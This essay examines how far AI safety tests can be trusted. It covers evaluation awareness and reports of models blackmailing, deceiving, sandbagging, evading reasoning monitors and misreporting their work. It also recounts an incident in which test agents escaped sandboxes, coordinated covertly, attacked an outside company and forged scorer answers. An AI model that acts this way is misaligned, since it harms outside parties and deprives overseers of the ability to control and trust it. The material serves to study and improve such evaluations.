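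In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo researcher Hobbhahn (2025) reported that covert behaviour rose when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and fell when they added it. Some of the drop from 13% to 0.4% could therefore come from models having learned to recognise tests.

A little arithmetic shows how much recognition would have to explain. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its test runs and behaves perfectly in them, and misbehaves at rate *r* in the rest. Testers will then measure

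*M* = (1 − *a*) × *r*

For o3, *M* was 13% before the training, so *r* was at least 13%. If the training did not change *r* and only taught the model to recognise tests, a measured rate of 0.4% would require 1 − *a* to be at most 0.4/13, or about 3%, so the model would have to recognise at least about 97% of the tests.

Hobbhahn reported that Apollo saw test recognition rise from 2% to 20.6% during a separate training run focused on capabilities, not during the anti-scheming training. If the same 20.6% applied to o3, recognition alone would have cut a rate of 13% only to about 10%. The true share may well be higher, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. But recognition alone would explain the measured thirtyfold drop only if the model recognised about 97% of tests, which seems unlikely. The anti-scheming training probably did change how the models behaved, though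 by less than thirtyfold.

### Guessing what the test is for

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested whether six models, working as agents, respected the warnings they came across during a long task. They compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, although one might have expected a model that recognises a test to behave better in it. The differences ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

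The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. They did so in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real runs. Their guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they guessed correctly that it was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% of runs where they thought it was about prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. A model that suspects such an attack has a reason to disregard a warning it finds there.

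Those figures alone can't show that the guess caused the behaviour, because a model that is bad at understanding warnings might also be bad at guessing what a test is for. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered it. They add that they could only roughly match the test with real situations, and that six models are too few for firm general conclusions.

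This result is compatible with Hobbhahn's. If a model recognises that a scenario with a secret affair and an imminent shutdown is a test, it can easily tell what the testers want to see, so it will probably behave well. A warning in the middle of a programming job could be a test of several things, and the model may prepare for the wrong one. Awareness of being tested can therefore make a model look safer than it is in one test and more dangerous than it is in another.

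According to Infobae, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) reports that each generation of models detects tests more easily, by noticing inconsistent replies from tools, artificial data, or obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular act. A setting that looked real to one generation may look fake to the next. A falling rate of misbehaviour across several generations could therefore partly reflect models recognising the test more easily, even if none has been trained on it.

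Anthropic has the same concern about its own models. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that the company acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this awareness are imperfect. The company also considers the possibility that models deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, because a person told them to or to improve their chances of release. Recognising a test can then distort results about capability as well as behaviour.

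### Telling the explanations apart

The most direct way to check whether a model was trained on similar scenarios is to test it on new ones that offer the same kind of temptation without the emails, the affair or the shutdown. If the model has only learned to behave well near its training examples, its rate of misbehaviour will rise again, as Sonnet 4.5's did. After Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the original blackmail test, a later study on its alignment research blog looked for misbehaviour across many simulated workplaces. It found agents that altered records, hid a change to a program's code, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human proxy. A score of zero on blackmail therefore covers only a small part of what people worried about in 2025, which was that an agent would harm its employer to get its way, though these findings don't show that blackmail itself has returned.

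To check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, testers can make the setting more realistic and see whether misbehaviour increases. New scenarios are less useful for this, because the model may recognise them as tests too. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* proposes using real conversations with a recent product, with identifying details removed. The tester keeps the opening of each conversation and has the unreleased model continue it. This is as close to ordinary use as testers can easily get. If the agent needs tools, however, the tester has to simulate the tools' outputs, and OpenAI found that a model may notice inconsistencies in them. Ordinary conversations also offer few opportunities for blackmail, so the method is better suited to finding common faults than rare, extreme ones.

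A third approach is to leave the scenario alone and change whether the model recognises it as a test, as in the experiments that Hobbhahn described. Counting how often a model writes "this is a test" misses recognition that it doesn't put into words. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra as highly aware of tests, sometimes without saying so. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can look for patterns of activity that differ between tests and real use, suppress them, and run the test again. If the misbehaviour returns, the model had probably been behaving well because it recognised the test. Researchers should also suppress unrelated patterns of similar strength for comparison, because any interference can make a model behave erratically.

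For everyday behaviour, records of real use come close to settling whether the problem has gone. Hsu and Arnesen could compare their test with Codex records because programmers' agents constantly encounter warnings. But Anthropic knew of no real case of blackmail before it changed the training, so finding none in the records afterwards would not show an improvement.

All of these checks assume that the model isn't skilfully hiding its intentions. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that if models often know they are being audited and can strategically conceal bad aims, an assessment that finds none is weak evidence that there are none. It suggests measuring how well models can do what concealment requires, starting with noticing an audit. It also cites a recent exercise in which researchers deliberately gave a model a problem and auditors failed to find it. This was a failed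 positive control of the kind described in the previous section.

The early Claude models were rather unlikely to be skilfully concealing their intentions, since one wrote out its plan to blackmail Kyle and noted that it might count as blackmail. The most plausible main reason for the improvement in Opus 4.5 is a real change of disposition, given this openness, the experiments on Sonnet 4 and the better behaviour of Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The case for such a change is weaker for newer models, which notice more tests. OpenAI reported, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, so a clean transcript from such a model is weaker evidence of a good disposition than one from 2025.

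### When a behaviour returns

Even a real change in a model's disposition may not carry over to the next version. In 2025 OpenAI reported "meaningful improvements" in reducing deception in GPT-5. A year later it planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle complex tasks with less human help, in October. In internal tests Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, and OpenAI shelved it in September 2026. Drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

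The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems did not name. Nobody has published the rates, so outsiders can't tell how much worse it did. OpenAI had reduced deception in its models but never eliminated it, and this case shows a partial return of the behaviour.

The cause is uncertain too. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the new model was better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's word for stopping before the work is done. An agent that has learned to keep going despite obstacles may also exceed the limits on its authority. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the balance was hard to find, and the company planned to investigate what had gone wrong. If greater persistence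 is the cause, developers should expect such setbacks regularly, because they will keep training agents to be more persistent.

A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, did reach the public. System card passages quoted by thezvi say that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work and showed more signs of recognising tests. Thezvi sees the similar scores as a sign of decline, since he expects tests to become more misleading over time. That may be too pessimistic, because Hsu and Arnesen found that models can also look worse in tests than they are in use. Still, it is hard to conclude from equal scores that two models behave the same way when one is more aware of being tested.

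OpenAI could see that GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse because it had the earlier version's results to compare. If it had dropped its deception tests after the progress of 2025, it might have learned of the decline from its customers. According to Infobae's summary of OpenAI's December account, the company considers detecting such setbacks one of the main uses of fixed sets of tests, though it admits that models may reason about how the tests are scored. Rerunning an old test is also usually much cheaper than building a new one, and a reduced version can serve as a sentinel test, a small check that testers keep running in case a threat returns.

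Repeated passes on an old test add little reassurance, as models learn about the test from public text or recognise its style. A new failure deserves attention, but it does not necessarily mean the model's disposition has got worse. A newer model may have misunderstood the test's purpose, as the models in the warnings study often did. Testers can check this by stating the purpose openly and seeing whether the failures stop.

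Testers should also run the previous model again at the same time, with the same tools and graders. If the old model now fails more often than it did a year ago, something in the test has changed, and the new model's failures may have the same cause. If the old model's results haven't changed and only the new one does worse, the testers have good evidence that the models differ, and can start looking for what changed in the training.

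## What does a test still measure after the attacker has changed?

Running last year's model again beside this year's will show only whether the two models differ. To find out whether anyone still attacks in the way the test assumes, a tester has to go back to the threat model and check its parts one at a time.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model names an actor, the actor's access and means, a target, and the harm a successful attack would cause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says its capability tests should approximate everything that the adversary in the threat model could get out of the AI model.

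*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 problems built from real software flaws, including some in the Linux kernel and Google's JavaScript engine. An agent gets a known flaw and has to write a working attack that uses it. Suppose a developer runs this test with ransomware gangs in mind. The gangs have some technical skill (actor) and use the developer's public service (access). They pick a published flaw and have the model write the attack (means). They go after companies that are slow to update their servers (target) and lock the companies' files for money (harm). The model solves 10% of the problems, and the developer decides this is low enough to release it with light safeguards.

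If the attackers are a government's hackers instead of gangs, the model adds less to their skill because they can already write such attacks. It could still help them write more attacks if they ran thousands of copies on different flaws. ExploitGym doesn't measure that benefit. A trial that timed experts with and without the model would come closer.

If the same gangs steal the model's weights, the 10% still holds, but only as a lower bound. Safeguard test results lose nearly all their value, because the gangs can run the model without the safeguards.

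A test result can lose more of its value when attackers change their methods. If the gangs stop waiting for published flaws and start looking for unknown ones, a low score is still somewhat reassuring, because they would have to turn any flaw they found into an attack, and the test covers that step. A high score would be a less complete warning than before, because the test doesn't cover the search for flaws. If the gangs give up on software flaws and trick employees into handing over passwords, the score is irrelevant to them. New methods can also defeat safeguard tests. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, mentions a hacking group that split a campaign among several AI agents to get around safeguards. A test that checks whether a model refuses one openly harmful request would miss this tactic.

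A test result still partly applies when attackers change targets. If the gangs move from company servers to the controllers that run factory machinery, some of the tested skills carry over, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why an attack crashed. The testers can't tell how much carries over until they try some problems involving the new target.

Finally, if the gangs start shutting down hospitals, the score is as accurate as before, but the developer has to lower the threshold. Some developers are trying to include harm in the measurement. Axios reports that Anthropic is building a benchmark with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others that rates jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) by their consequences as well as by whether they work.

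### How security tests age

Even if the gangs never change their plans, the test becomes less representative of their attacks because the software they target keeps changing. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks et al., 2026) argues that security benchmarks go out of date faster than most others. Its examples include Cybench, with 40 challenges, and CyberGym, with 1,507 known flaws, both of which Anthropic used on its models. Both sets stay fixed while software makers repair the flaws, new kinds of flaw appear, and published solutions end up in the training text of later models.

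Abdelnabi and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary benchmark from 2024. By 2026, most of its flaws have been public for so long that a new model can recall the fixes, so the model scores much higher, though it may be no better at finding flaws. They also hypothesize that familiarity with the format of such tests raises scores even when a model has never seen the particular problems.

Memorised answers make a model look more dangerous than it is, while flaws missing from the test can make it look safer, because it may be good at attacks that the test doesn't include. The two errors might cancel out without anyone being able to tell from the score.

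Security researchers have been slow to give up old tests before. They went on using data from the 1990s to test intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for break-ins. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, such datasets were obsolete within two years of release but stayed in wide use for more than a decade. A detector could do well on them by recognising attacks that hardly anybody still tried.

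Old flaws still matter somewhat, though. Outdated software was among the weaknesses in the simulated networks that Claude Opus 5 attacked successfully. A high score on flaws that software makers fixed years ago is still fair evidence of danger to anyone whose machines never got the fixes, but much weaker evidence of danger to everyone else.

Abdelnabi and colleagues propose running a security benchmark like a consumer price index. Statisticians track the price of a basket of goods and revise the basket as people's shopping changes. Benchmark maintainers would replace tasks as companies update their systems. New tasks could come from competitions held every few months, or from software that turns newly published flaws into problems of a known difficulty. AI agents could also write tasks, but their tasks would miss any blind spots they share with the agents under test. A more radical option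 is to test agents on live systems, much as companies pay outsiders to report flaws in their live products. This would keep the test current but put those systems at some risk.

Changing the tasks makes scores hard to compare over time. If last year's model scored 60% on last year's tasks and this year's model scores 50% on new ones, the new model may be weaker, or the tasks may be harder. Running the old model on the new tasks would show whether the new model is weaker, but this isn't possible for someone who has only the published scores or for a tester who no longer has access to the old model.

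As a compromise, Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for comparison across years and running it alongside a live set drawn from recent flaws and competitions. A model that improves on the stable set but not on the live one has probably memorised some answers. The stable set will still become outdated, so testers also need criteria for retiring it.

Evaluators could at least attach an expiry date to each result. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) recommends that they report how long a result stays valid. The recommendation is meant for future models that keep learning after release, but ordinary cyber results expire too, because attackers and software change even when the model doesn't.

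### The pesticide paradox

A fixed test also becomes less informative as people repair the faults it finds. Boris Beizer, who wrote textbooks on software testing, called this the pesticide paradox. A farmer who sprays the same poison every year ends up with the insects that the poison doesn't kill. Suppose a program has 50 faults and a fixed set of checks catches 30 of them. After programmers repair those 30, the checks all pass, although 20 faults remain. Later passes show that the repaired faults haven't come back, which is useful because careless changes do bring faults back, but they are no evidence about the other 20.

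Among AI evaluations, the paradox mainly affects tests of safeguards and behaviour, because developers fix the failures these tests reveal. A developer who learns that 30 jailbreaks work will train the model or its filters to stop them. Resisting known attacks doesn't show resistance to new ones, because the developer prepared for the known ones and attackers can use others. Similarly, Anthropic's training on scenarios that resembled the blackmail test nearly stopped the blackmail, but other misbehaviour continued.

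The paradox mostly doesn't affect capability tests, because a developer who sees a high hacking score usually adds safeguards and leaves the ability in place. Leaked answers are a bigger problem for these tests, because they raise the score. So an old capability test may overstate the danger, while an old safeguard test tends to understate it.

### Attackers who go elsewhere

Safeguards that stop attackers on one model may lead some of them to switch to another. This displacement can make a threat appear to have receded when much of it has only moved.

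Suppose 100 attackers a year use one company's model, which raises each one's chance of success by five percentage points and so adds five successful attacks a year. The company tightens its safeguards and all 100 leave. Twenty give up, and 80 switch to an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, which raises their chances by four points. That still adds 3.2 successful attacks a year. The company now sees no attackers in its records, but the number of attacks added by AI models has fallen by only 1.8 a year.

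With *N* attackers, of whom a share *s* switch, and with *u* and *v* as the help that the first and second models give, the safeguards prevent

*N* × (*u* − *s* × *v*)

attacks. If everyone switches to an equally helpful model, they prevent none. They prevent the most when the alternative is weak or hard to use.

Open-weight models are catching up with closed ones in hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months in 2025, according to an August 2026 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. An attacker who loses access to a closed model can therefore expect something comparable within months, often with weaker protections. These figures don't measure how many attackers actually switch. The share may be well below 100%, since running a large model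 takes hardware and skill that casual attackers may lack.

If a downloadable model is just as capable, a developer's test may still measure its own model correctly, but the developer has less reason to hold that model back because of the score. OpenAI's framework has a marginal risk clause for roughly this case, which applies when another developer releases a system at one of the framework's two danger levels, High or Critical, without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability. It must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also acknowledge the change publicly. To avoid a race to the bottom, it must keep its own safeguards more protective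 than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

The clause allows weaker safeguards but doesn't excuse OpenAI from testing. OpenAI would probably need more tests to use the clause, because it can't judge the effect on overall risk without knowing how its model compares with the other one. For its newest model, the comparison will often favor keeping the safeguards, because open-weight models are still months behind and weaker safeguards would give attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. The case for relaxing safeguards is stronger for a model that open-weight competitors have already matched.

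The condition about overall risk matters most of the three. Being "more protective" than a downloadable model is easy, since users can strip out most of the downloadable model's safeguards, and a public acknowledgement does not prevent attacks. OpenAI itself judges the overall risk. The clause dates from April 2025, and a year later OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

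### When the model under test is the attacker

All of these attackers are people who use a model as a tool. In July 2026, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym on its own models, the models themselves attacked an outside company.

OpenAI (2026) said it ran the test to measure how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block such work switched off. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. They reported that each agent was instructed to attack a particular program only through one specified flaw. The test therefore measured how well a single agent could turn a known flaw into an attack.

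OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments connected to the outside only through a service for installing software packages. Containment depended on three assumptions: that the agents could not get past this service, that they could not contact one another, and that they would keep to the specified flaw or at least fail harmlessly. OpenAI later wrote in a technical report that the network controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time". It had been concerned about unapproved network traffic, connections to prohibited sites and too little visibility into what a model was doing.

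All three assumptions failed. METR found that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of its production systems, and OpenAI says they downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face stopped the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

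The test was part of the cause. It was only two months old, going by the date Willison gives for the paper describing it. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw. They hadn't intended this. Many of the agents given impossible tasks looked for another way to pass.

OpenAI first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. A month later, METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 participants who joined at the busiest time. They classified understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30%. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully. If METR is right, removing the impossible tasks might have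 removed the main motive for the attack, but locking the solutions away more securely would not have.

OpenAI had also repaired one weakness shortly before the attack. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and in early July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI closed the hole they had used, wiped their messages and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to communicate and another way onto the internet. As with Beizer's faults, repairing the known weakness left undiscovered ones in place.

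The threat actor was now a large group of AI agents with access to OpenAI's own research network, and the target was a company outside the test. Vetting customers or closing suspicious accounts does nothing about such an actor. OpenAI had foreseen the general danger fifteen months earlier. Its 2025 framework warned that a model with High hacking ability that could also act alone for long periods might get past sandboxes and monitoring, but the company had not built a test environment that could withstand such a model.

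Others had warned about test environments in particular. Abdelnabi and colleagues wrote in May that the environment must be more secure than the target, or an agent may find it easier to attack the test than to do the task. If the task is impossible, attacking even a very secure environment may be easier. In the month of the incident, the co-founder of an AI security company told Axios that models' attempts to escape their sandboxes were making isolated tests harder to run.

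The incident also makes ExploitGym scores harder to interpret. METR found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They kept looking for other methods because they expected the scorer to search their records for signs of cheating. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the forged answers would have earned full marks. Since 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible, a score well above 70% would suggest cheating. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose a way to detect cheating that is less likely to provoke it than an impossible task. Testers would hide random values where an honest agent has no reason to look, and distrust the score of any agent that repeats one.

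Low scores have also become less reassuring. An agent that spent its time on the scorer instead of the task may get a low score on a task it could have solved. Scores for agents working alone also don't measure what they can do together. METR found that the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. Anderson concludes more generally that the safety properties of individual agents often don't carry over to groups.

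The incident is weaker evidence about OpenAI's products. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol, but without the filters that customers encounter. METR thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, although it did not investigate this. The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic and Meta later found that their own models had also broken into companies from supposedly sealed test environments.

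A developer that reruns an old hacking test on a stronger model therefore has to check the containment first, even if the criminals it was worried about have moved on. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest telling agents to break the test environment on purpose, and treating it as secure enough if they fail within a set budget, such as $10,000. They acknowledge that this is no guarantee. One agent with $10,000 might well have missed the danger in July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, many of which ran for days and could build on one another's discoveries. A useful trial would have to let many agents work together for as long as the real test allows.

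## How much should a passed test lower concern, and when is another test not worth its cost?

Suppose a developer thinks its new model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous capability. The model then passes a test that detects the capability, when present, 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 models with the same odds, 500 would have the capability, and the test would miss 100 of those. If the test never raises a false alarm, the 500 models without the capability would all pass. So 100 of the 600 passing models would have the capability, and the developer's concern should fall from 50% to about 17%.

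The same count works for other numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is present before the test, which statisticians call the prior. Let *s* be the test's sensitivity, the probability that it raises an alarm when the threat is present. A model can pass because the threat is present and the test missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *s*), or because the threat is absent, which has probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1 − *ps*, so the probability that the threat is present after a pass is

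*q* = *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

A useless test, with *s* = 0, leaves concern unchanged, and a perfect one reduces it to zero. For tests in between, the remaining concern depends on the prior as well as the test. A developer who was 90% sure of the danger should still be 64% sure after a pass on the same test.

Veterinarians have the same problem when a cattle-trading country has to show that its herds are free of a disease. They can't test every animal with a perfect test, so they have to work out how much a run of negative results proves. Martin, Cameron and Greiner (2007), in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*, showed how to estimate the sensitivity of each part of a country's surveillance, combine these estimates, and calculate the probability that the country is free of the disease. Their method also uses results from earlier years. Meletis, Conrady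 and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, say it is now the standard method.

The method assumes that there are no false alarms. Meletis and colleagues justify this by noting that investigators follow up every positive result until they confirm it or rule it out. An AI developer can do the same by having experts examine each alarm. The assumption also has little effect on how much a pass lowers concern. If 5% of harmless models set off an alarm that nobody corrected, a pass in the opening example would leave a concern of 17.4% instead of 16.7%.

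### Concern grows back between tests

A pass applies to one model, and the next release may bring the threat back. Let *r* be the chance that this happens. The threat is absent from the next release only if it is absent now and doesn't return, so the prior for the next test is

1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)

In an illustrative case with *p* = 0.5, *s* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.1, the first pass lowers concern to 0.17. By the next release it has risen to 0.25, and a second pass lowers it to 0.063. The developer then decides the threat has gone and drops the test. After five more releases, concern is back at 0.45, close to where it started, although nobody has seen any sign of danger.

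That rise comes entirely from the assumed 10% chance of return. With *r* = 0.01, five untested releases would raise concern only to 0.11. People who agree about an old test's past results may therefore still disagree about whether to keep it, because they differ on how easily the threat could come back.

Keeping the test doesn't help much if it has lost most of its sensitivity, which can happen when models learn to recognise it or attackers change their methods. If sensitivity has fallen to 0.1 by the second release, a pass lowers concern only from 0.25 to 0.23, whereas a pass on the original test would have lowered it to 0.063, and the developer would report both results as a pass.

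Even a good test that a developer runs at every release can't lower concern indefinitely. If *r* and *s* stay constant and *r* is smaller than *s*, the prior before each test settles at *r*/*s*. At that level, each pass removes as much concern as grows back before the next test. In the example, the prior settles at 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%, and each pass lowers it to 2.8%. Raising the sensitivity to 0.95 would lower the figure after a pass to 0.6%. If the sensitivity has dropped to 0.1, the same as the chance of return, concern keeps rising even if every test is passed.

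*An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance* (Watkins, Martin and colleagues, 2009) applied the veterinary method to polio in Australia and found this levelling-off. Doctors there report children who suddenly develop limp paralysis, and a laboratory tests the children's stools for the virus. At most about 2% of infected people become paralysed, so the system misses most infections. The researchers estimated that if one person in 100,000 were infected (about 200 people), a month of surveillance would have an 8.2% chance of finding a case.

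They started from an even chance that Australia was free of polio. They put the chance of polio returning at about 1 in 360 per month, because the country had detected one imported case in 30 years. If every test result was negative, the probability that Australia was polio-free rose to 86.2% after two years, 96.9% after five and 97.8% after ten, and was still 97.8% after twenty.

A better test would have achieved more than those extra years did. Only 29% of the reported children had given adequate stool samples, against the World Health Organization's target of 80%. Watkins and colleagues calculated that meeting the organisation's targets would raise the monthly sensitivity to 23.8%, and that three years of negative results would then give 99.4%.

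The answer also depends on how small an outbreak the system has to find. If one person in a million were infected, about 20 people, the monthly sensitivity would be 0.9%, and five years of negative results would raise the probability of freedom from infection only from 50% to 56.5%. Veterinarians therefore choose in advance a "design prevalence", the lowest level of infection that the surveillance is meant to detect. AI testers need an equivalent, because a test that reliably catches a model that completes an attack in half its attempts may easily miss one that succeeds once in a thousand.

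It makes sense to set that level below the point where serious damage begins. A country loses its disease-free status for bovine brucellosis, a cattle disease, and with it some of its trade, once 0.2% of its herds are infected. *Evaluation of the cost-effectiveness of bovine brucellosis surveillance in a disease-free country* therefore examined whether surveillance could detect the disease at 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.02% of herds. Looking for lower levels takes more surveillance but makes an outbreak cheaper to stop.

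### What three hundred clean runs prove

An obvious way to raise sensitivity is to run the test more often. If a model fails with probability *f* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of being misled, so they look for the failure rate at which a clean series would be that unlikely:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

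For 300 runs this gives 0.99%. A quick approximation is 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. Three hundred clean runs are therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, while three clean runs are good evidence only that it is below 63%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that each prompt in one large safety benchmark is usually run once or three times. That is enough to cover many kinds of risk, but too few runs to measure how often a model fails on any one prompt.

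A failure rate just under 1% may still be far too high. If people use a product a million times in situations like those in the test, that rate allows for almost 10,000 failures. A model that fails once in a thousand runs has a 74% chance of passing all 300 runs.

The limit also covers only the situations that the testers sampled. If they ran one prompt 300 times, it applies to that prompt with those settings, and if they drew 300 prompts at random from a large collection, it applies to that collection. An attacker will look for a prompt outside the collection. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the safety of medical treatments, gives advice that also applies here. When a trial reports no harmful effects, the reader should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

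Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how large a benchmark must be for a clean result to be substantial evidence of safety. The calculation compares a model that produces harmful output at some rate with one that does so half as often, because a 50% reduction is the improvement safety reports most commonly claim. If the worse model fails on 1% of prompts, 138 prompts without a failure halve the odds that the tester has the worse model, and 458 cut them to a tenth. AdvBench, a public benchmark with 520 prompts, is large enough for both. But if the worse model fails on one prompt in 1,000, 520 prompts without a failure only lower the probability that the tester has it from 50% to about 44%. Even 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot halve the odds if the worse model's failure rate is below about 14 in a million.

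A clean benchmark can be good evidence about common failures but almost none about very rare ones. For rare failures, Kaur recommends better attacks rather than more prompts. Suppose a team of attackers would break 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. In the one-in-a-thousand case, one failed campaign by this team is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts. If the team would also break 90% of safe models, its failure would be no evidence of safety, even though its success rate against dangerous models is the same.

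All of this assumes that the test could detect the threat if testers ran it often enough. Let *c* be the probability that it could. With probability 1 − *c* it has some blind spot, and then every run comes out clean whether the threat is present or not. However many runs the testers add, the sensitivity can't exceed *c*. If *c* is 0.7 and the prior is 0.25, concern can't fall below

0.25 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.09

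The same limit applies to repeated passes on one unchanged model. The earlier example treated each pass as an independent 80% chance to catch the threat. But if the test missed the threat because of a blind spot, it will miss it again.

Physicists' calculations of very small risks have a similar weakness. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. They suppose a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the possible flaw, so repeating the calculation more precisely would barely change it.

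Ord and colleagues recommend adding an independent argument, and the equivalent for testers is a different kind of test. If a second test also has a 70% chance of being able to detect the threat, and its blind spots are independent of the first test's, the minimum falls from 9% to about 3%. Real tests probably share some blind spots, though. A model might recognise both tests and behave well in both for that reason, and then the second pass would add little evidence.

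### When the result would not change the decision

A test's false alarm rate has little effect on how much a pass should lower concern, but once a threat has become rare, it greatly affects how likely an alarm is to be true. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, so 5% of harmless models set it off. If 20% of models have the dangerous capability, 80% of the alarms are true. If only 1% have it, 14% are true. The test is as accurate as before, but experts now have to investigate about seven alarms to find one real threat.

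To decide whether that is worth the trouble, a developer has to measure the harm from the threat and the burdens of the safeguard and the test in the same unit. Suppose that an undetected threat does 100 units of harm, and that a safeguard with a burden of 5 units would prevent all of it. Without a test, the developer should use the safeguard if 100*p* is more than 5, which means if *p* is above 5%.

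At *p* = 0.04, the developer would skip the safeguard if it had no test, and expect a loss of 4. With the test, it can add the safeguard only after an alarm. The chance of a true alarm is 3.2% and of a false one 4.8%, so the safeguard adds 0.08 × 5 = 0.4 to the expected loss. There is also a 0.8% chance that the threat is real and the test misses it, which adds another 0.8. The test lowers the expected loss from 4 to 1.2, so the developer should run it if it costs less than 2.8.

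The same test is worth only 0.055 at *p* = 0.004 and nothing at *p* = 0.003. At 0.003, only 4.6% of alarms would be true, which is below the 5% needed to justify the safeguard. A developer who trusts these numbers would therefore ignore an alarm, and so has no reason to run the test even if it is free.

Doctors have used this reasoning for decades. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two limits for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower limit, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between, where the result can change the treatment. With the costs above, the limits for the developer are about 0.3% and 20%. If the chance of the threat is above 20%, even a pass leaves it above 5%, so the developer should add the safeguard whatever the result. In a medical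 example from a National Academies Press report, a patient's probability of disease is 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. Many doctors would treat in both cases and so see no point in using the test for diagnosis.

Both limits change with the size of the harm. The table shows the value of the test, before subtracting the test's own cost, for two levels of harm. The safeguard still costs 5.

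| Probability of the threat | Harm of 100 | Harm of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.8 | 0 (add the safeguard anyway) |
| 2% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.4% | 0.055 | 2.9 |
| 0.3% | 0 (ignore an alarm) | 2.1 |
| 0.03% | 0 (ignore an alarm) | 0 (ignore an alarm) |

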